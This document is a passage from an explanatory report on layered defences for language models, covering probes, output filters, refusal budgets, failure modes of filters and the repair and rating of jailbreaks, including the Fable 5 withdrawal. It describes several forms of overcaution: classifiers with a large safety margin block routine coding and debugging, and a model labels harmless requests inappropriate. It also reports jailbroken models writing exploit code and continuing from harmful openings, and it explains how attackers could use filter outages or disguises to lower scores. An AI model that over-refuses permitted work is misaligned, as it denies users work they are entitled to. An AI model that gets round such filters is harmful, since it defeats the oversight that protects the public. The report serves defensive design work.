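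The student needs its own attack test because distillation can preserve skills but lose refusals. Running the same attacks on teacher and student lets the developer concentrate on the requests where their results differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 attacked requests include 15 that break both models, 5 that break only the teacher and 25 that break only the student. The attack success rate is then 4% for the teacher and 8% for the student. If distillation had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about once in 3,000 tests. The developer should also search for new attacks on the student, because attacks found against the teacher may miss weaknesses that only the student has. Any further adversarial training should happen at this stage, before the developer fits a filter to the student's replies, because the training will change those replies.

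Training the filters requires harmful replies from the student, and a well-trained student writes very few. A developer can add synthetic harmful text or replies from earlier versions of the model, but the student's few real failures are the best evidence of what the filters will have to catch. The developer should keep some of these failures out of the training data and use them to test the finished filters.

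Developers need their service's own traffic to set thresholds, because public conversations are only a rough substitute. Cunningham and colleagues set the older pair of filters and the exchange classifier to refuse the same share of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but the older pair refused almost twice as much live traffic as the exchange classifier. The two systems guarded different Claude models, so the traffic may have differed too, but a developer who relied on WildChat would have expected both to refuse live traffic at the same rate.

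Measuring such low rates takes a lot of traffic. At a true rate of 0.05%, a sample of 100,000 harmless requests gives about 50 false alarms, though the count could easily range from 37 to 66 by chance. The developer can collect this sample in a shadow deployment, which flags requests without blocking them. People still have to read the flagged requests, since some may be real attacks.

The attack on the complete system comes last because it's the only test of how the layers fail together. The developer should score the text that reached the user, because counting every flagged attack as stopped can understate the attack success rate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge about their probe test. If the test leads to a repair, the developer has to repeat every later step it affects.

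### When the model changes

An activation probe is tied to one set of weights. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations $h$ by learned weights $w$ and adds a constant $a$:

$$z = w \cdot h + a.$$

If a distilled student has 4,096 activations per layer and its teacher has 8,192, the teacher's probe can't run on the student. Retraining a model without changing its size is riskier, because the old probe still runs and can miss harmful text without the system reporting an error. Suppose the probe has $w=(1,0)$ and $a=0$, and a harmful exchange has activations $(3,1)$, so its score is 3. If retraining moves the activations for the same text to $(1,3)$, the score falls to 1, which is below a threshold of 2.

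Cunningham and colleagues ran their probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the probe in their final system reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards. A probe might still work nearly as well after a small update to the model. The developer can check by running the probe on a stored set of harmful and harmless exchanges after every update. But the stored replies come from the older model, so this check doesn't test how the probe handles new kinds of reply.

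A text filter can run behind any model, but its accuracy may differ from one model to another. Some of the self-distilled Qwen's replies called a harmless request inappropriate and then answered it. If a model did the same with a harmful request, a filter that had learned to treat refusal language as a sign of safety could let the answer through. A filter might also wrongly flag a refusal that repeats alarming words, such as "I can't write an email that asks customers for their passwords". The user loses little, but the flag could count against their account.

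A classifier that screened the training data, as one did for Gemini, shouldn't be the only test of the retrained model, because the model's remaining bad replies are disproportionately ones the classifier misses. If it detects only a fifth of them, the measured attack success rate will be 1% when the true rate is 5%.

A judge trained on other data helps, and people should also read a random sample of the replies that the classifier passed. If they read 300 and find none harmful, probably less than 1% of all passed replies are harmful.

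### A latency budget

In this invented latency budget, the main model takes 400 milliseconds to process a prompt and then 20 milliseconds to write each token. A text filter takes 150 milliseconds to check the prompt. If the filter runs first, every user waits an extra 150 milliseconds. If both start together, the filter finishes while the model is still processing the prompt, so it adds no delay. The system wastes some computation on prompts that the filter then blocks, but not much if it blocks few prompts. A probe has to wait for the main model's activations, but then it takes almost no time.

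A cascade delays only some users. Suppose the text filter passes 5% of prompts to a larger classifier that takes another 600 milliseconds. The larger classifier's verdict arrives 750 milliseconds after the request, which is 350 milliseconds after the model is ready to write. The average delay across all users is 17.5 milliseconds, but a toxicologist whose prompts often look suspicious might wait 350 milliseconds nearly every time. The model can write during the wait if the system holds the text back.

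Checking the reply causes a larger delay. Suppose the system shows text in batches of $b$ tokens and releases each batch only after the filter has scored it. With $g$ for the time to write a token and $k$ for the time to check a batch, the first text appears later by

$$(b-1)g + k.$$

The table uses $g=20$ milliseconds and, for simplicity, $k=100$ milliseconds for every batch size. The reply has 600 tokens.

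| Tokens per batch | Added wait for the first text | Checks per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 seconds | 120 |
| 25 | 0.58 seconds | 24 |
| 100 | 2.08 seconds | 6 |
| 600 (whole reply) | 12.08 seconds | 1 |

The end of the reply arrives only 0.1 seconds late in every row, because the filter checks one batch while the model writes the next. The delay stays at 0.1 seconds as long as checking a batch takes no longer than writing one. With five tokens per batch, both take 100 milliseconds, so any slowdown in the filter would make the delay grow throughout the reply.

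Smaller batches show text sooner but give the filter less text to judge before the user sees it. If the filter fires $d$ tokens after the harmful part begins, and the system always holds back the latest $h$ tokens, the user sees $\max(0, d-h)$ harmful tokens. Smoothing the filter's scores increases $d$. Suppose a probe averages its last 16 scores and fires when the average rises above zero. If ordinary tokens score −2 and harmful ones 3, it fires at the seventh harmful token. At 20 milliseconds per token, holding back seven tokens delays the text by 140 milliseconds and hides all the harmful ones. If the harm becomes recognisable only after 60 tokens, hiding it requires a delay of 1.2 seconds.

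### Sharing a refusal limit

Suppose the developer lets the whole system refuse at most 1% of harmless requests. The more of these requests the model refuses, the fewer the filter can block. The table compares three invented versions of the model, each with the filter threshold that brings the system's refusals of harmless requests to about 1%.

| Adversarial training | Harmless requests the model refuses | Harmless answers the filter blocks | Attacks that beat the model | Of these, missed by the filter | Attacks that beat both |
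|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.2% | 0.8% | 12% | 5% | 0.60% |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.4% | 6% | 8% | 0.48% |
| Heavy | 0.9% | 0.1% | 4% | 20% | 0.80% |

Heavy training produces the safest model but the least safe system, because the filter has to be so lenient that it misses a fifth of the remaining attacks. With $p(r)$ for the share of attacks that beat a model refusing a share $r$ of harmless requests, and $m(b)$ for the filter's miss rate when it blocks a share $b$, the best split satisfies

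$$\frac{p'(r)}{p(r)} \approx \frac{m'(b)}{m(b)}.$$

In words, one more refusal per thousand harmless requests should reduce a layer's failures by the same percentage whether the model or the filter makes it. If the reduction would be larger for the filter, the developer should make the filter stricter and the model less strict. The formula treats $m$ as independent of the model, but $m$ depends on the model because a different model leaves the filter different attacks to catch, so a developer has to measure each pairing of model and filter.

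The experiments described earlier lack the figures needed for such a table. The refusal rates for the adversarially trained versions of Qwen come from XSTest's alarming-looking prompts. The rate on ordinary traffic could be far lower, but nobody has reported it for those models.

OpenAI also uses training and blocking together in public deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's defences, and gives alignment and system-level controls more importance as access widens. In its account of distillation, published the same month, OpenAI distinguishes requests the original model would have refused from requests its safeguards would have blocked. The model can therefore refuse the requests it recognises, and the safeguards act when it doesn't.

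### When a filter fires

When a streaming filter stops a reply, the system has to deal with the part already written. It can remove that text from the screen, though the user may have read or copied it. It should also delete the text from the model's context. Otherwise the user can ask the model to continue from a harmful opening, and both adversarially trained versions of Llama sometimes complied when they started from one.

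Stopping an agent is harder because it may be halfway through a task. If the agent has deleted the old copies of some files but not yet saved the new ones, stopping it could do more damage than letting it finish. The system should therefore check each action before carrying it out, and save enough information to undo earlier actions.

Explaining exactly why the filter stopped a reply helps an honest user rephrase the request, but it also helps an attacker adapt. Even without an explanation, the point where the reply stops shows roughly which words triggered the filter. Releasing text in batches makes the stopping point less informative.

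When a filter blocks a request, the system can send it to another model so that the user can still get an answer. For example, when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. False alarms then do less harm, but the fallback model receives a higher share of harmful requests. In the earlier example of rare attacks, harmful requests were about 1,900 times as common among flagged requests as in ordinary traffic. The developer therefore has to test the fallback model against attacks too, using the kinds of request that trigger the filter.

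Falling back to another model can also make test results misleading. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 in June 2026 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a tester who didn't record which model replied would have reported Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

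### When a filter doesn't answer

A filter can also crash or take too long. The system can then fail open and show the reply unchecked, or fail closed and block it. Suppose a filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. A system that fails closed would refuse 0.1% of harmless requests, twice the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest system flags. The refusal budget should therefore account for the filter's reliability as well as its accuracy.

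Average attack success rates understate the risk of failing open, because attackers can choose when to attack. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed without the filter and 0.5% with it. If the filter is down 0.1% of the time, the average success rate rises from 0.5% to about 0.51%. But an attacker who notices an outage can send every attack during it, and 10% of them will succeed. An attacker who can cause an outage, perhaps by overloading the filter, doesn't have to wait for one.

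A cascade needs a separate rule for what happens when each stage fails. If the larger classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' final system failed, and the system blocked every request waiting for it, refusals would rise about 110-fold, to 5.5% of traffic. The system could instead block requests based on the probe's score alone, using a higher threshold than the one for passing requests to the larger classifier. The developer should choose that threshold and test the reduced system against attacks before an outage happens.

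OpenAI designed a related control, a service that can stop the models used in its research, to fail closed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that if the service fails, OpenAI blocks all requests to the models until it works again.

### Repairing a filter or retraining the model

After release, a developer can repair a filter faster than the model it guards. Lowering the filter's threshold takes effect almost immediately, but it blocks more harmless requests on every subject the filter covers. Training a new filter takes longer but can target one attack. The main model doesn't have to change, though the developer has to reset the new filter's threshold and test the system against attacks again.

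Retraining the main model means repeating much of the build. The developer has to train it on the new attacks, check that it has kept its skills, distil it again if users receive a smaller version, and refit the probe before setting thresholds and testing the system with attacks.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers succeed 100 times a day with a newly discovered method. A new filter is ready after 5 days and stops 95% of these attacks. A retrained model is ready after 40 days and stops the rest. The filter reduces the number of successful attacks before the retrained model is ready from 4,000 to 675, with 500 in the first 5 days and 175 in the next 35.

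Retraining may still be useful even though the filter does so well here, because each targeted repair to the filter can add false alarms. If every repair blocks another 0.02% of harmless requests, 20 repairs use up the 0.4% that the medium version in the refusal table allows its filter. Retraining can remove the underlying weakness and let the developer relax the filter again. Unlike filter repairs, it also protects copies of the model running without a filter. But retraining isn't guaranteed to work, as Anthropic's early fine-tuning experiments showed.

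Repairs can also make a filter less strict. In August 2026, Anthropic described how it had reduced false alarms in Fable 5's biology classifier. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful content and dual-use research. The main model didn't need to change.

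### The return of Fable 5

The best-documented filter repair followed a US government order of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block this behaviour, announced it on 30 June and restored access the next day.

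The repair therefore took at most 18 days, from the order to the announcement. That period included reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so training the classifier may have taken much less time. Anthropic doesn't describe retraining Fable 5 itself.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining replies may contain information too vague to help an attacker. It doesn't give the number of trials or say whether the test included variations designed to get past the new classifier. It says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their view. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributes the 99% figure to Anthropic and offers no independent measurement.

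Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at the original launch. A rate per session can't be compared directly with a rate per request. If each session has 20 requests and the safeguards flag each request independently with a probability of 0.25%, they will interrupt about 4.9% of sessions.

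Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would initially block some harmless requests and that the company was working to improve them. Anthropic had chosen a large "safety margin", so the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless.

The margin works like a lower threshold. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. A disguise that lowers the score by 0.5 brings it to 0.4, and the request gets through. With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier still blocks it. A disguise that lowers the score by more than 0.6 would still get through. The lower threshold also turns every harmless request scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 into a false alarm.

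In a later post, Anthropic explained where it wants these limits to fall. The classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
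| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow |

By this standard, the new classifier's extra false alarms fall largely in the category Anthropic most wants to allow. They also affect the kind of work Moussouris had defended.

The security gained in return may have been small. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Several less capable models also found the same vulnerabilities. If those results are representative, Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. But the results cover only the vulnerabilities in the report. The technique would have been more serious if it had also worked on flaws that no other model could find, and Anthropic says it exposed no such capability.

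### Ranking repairs

The Fable 5 case showed that developers and governments had no common way to decide how urgent a jailbreak is. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't rank jailbreaks for chemical weapons or unsafe images.

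Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains the four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Similar capability to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can run it with little effort |
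| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. Suppose one jailbreak scores 0, 3, 3 and 3, and another scores 3, 1, 1 and 0. The first gives attackers nothing new, while the second gives a few experts almost everything the unguarded model can do, but adding the scores would rank the first higher, 9 to 5. Limiting the rating by capability gain keeps the first from taking priority just because it's easy to find and use.

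According to Anthropic, the technique that led to Fable 5 being taken out of service would score zero for capability gain. The Forum says that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings. A zero would have supported a slower repair, with more time to reduce false alarms. But Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum and had an interest in showing that the technique was minor, so someone other than the affected developer should check the score.

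Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July. It also uses capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery, and it puts a jailbreak in the lowest of five levels if the capability gain is zero. For other jailbreaks, developers can raise the calculated level, for example if no repair will be available soon, but they can't lower it. This helps in planning a hybrid defence because it gives priority to weaknesses that a new filter can't fix and that may require retraining.

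Both proposals measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak can become less serious without being fixed. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before any other tool did would have received a high rating, but one that let a model find it today would score zero. Developers therefore have to re-rate unfixed jailbreaks as other models and tools improve.

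The moving baseline also means that weak safeguards at one company can lower the rating of a jailbreak at another. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 above $14,200, more than a hundred times the figure for Grok 4.5. If Grok 4.5 could do the same harmful task equally well, a new jailbreak for Fable 5 would add little to what attackers could already do. A low rating would fairly reflect the immediate danger, but if every developer used such ratings to postpone repairs, they would all be held to the standard of the weakest model.

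The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. Even a finished rating would only help a developer decide which jailbreak to repair first. The developer would still have to choose between changing the filter and retraining the model, based on how much harmless traffic the new filter would block and how soon a retrained model could replace the old one.
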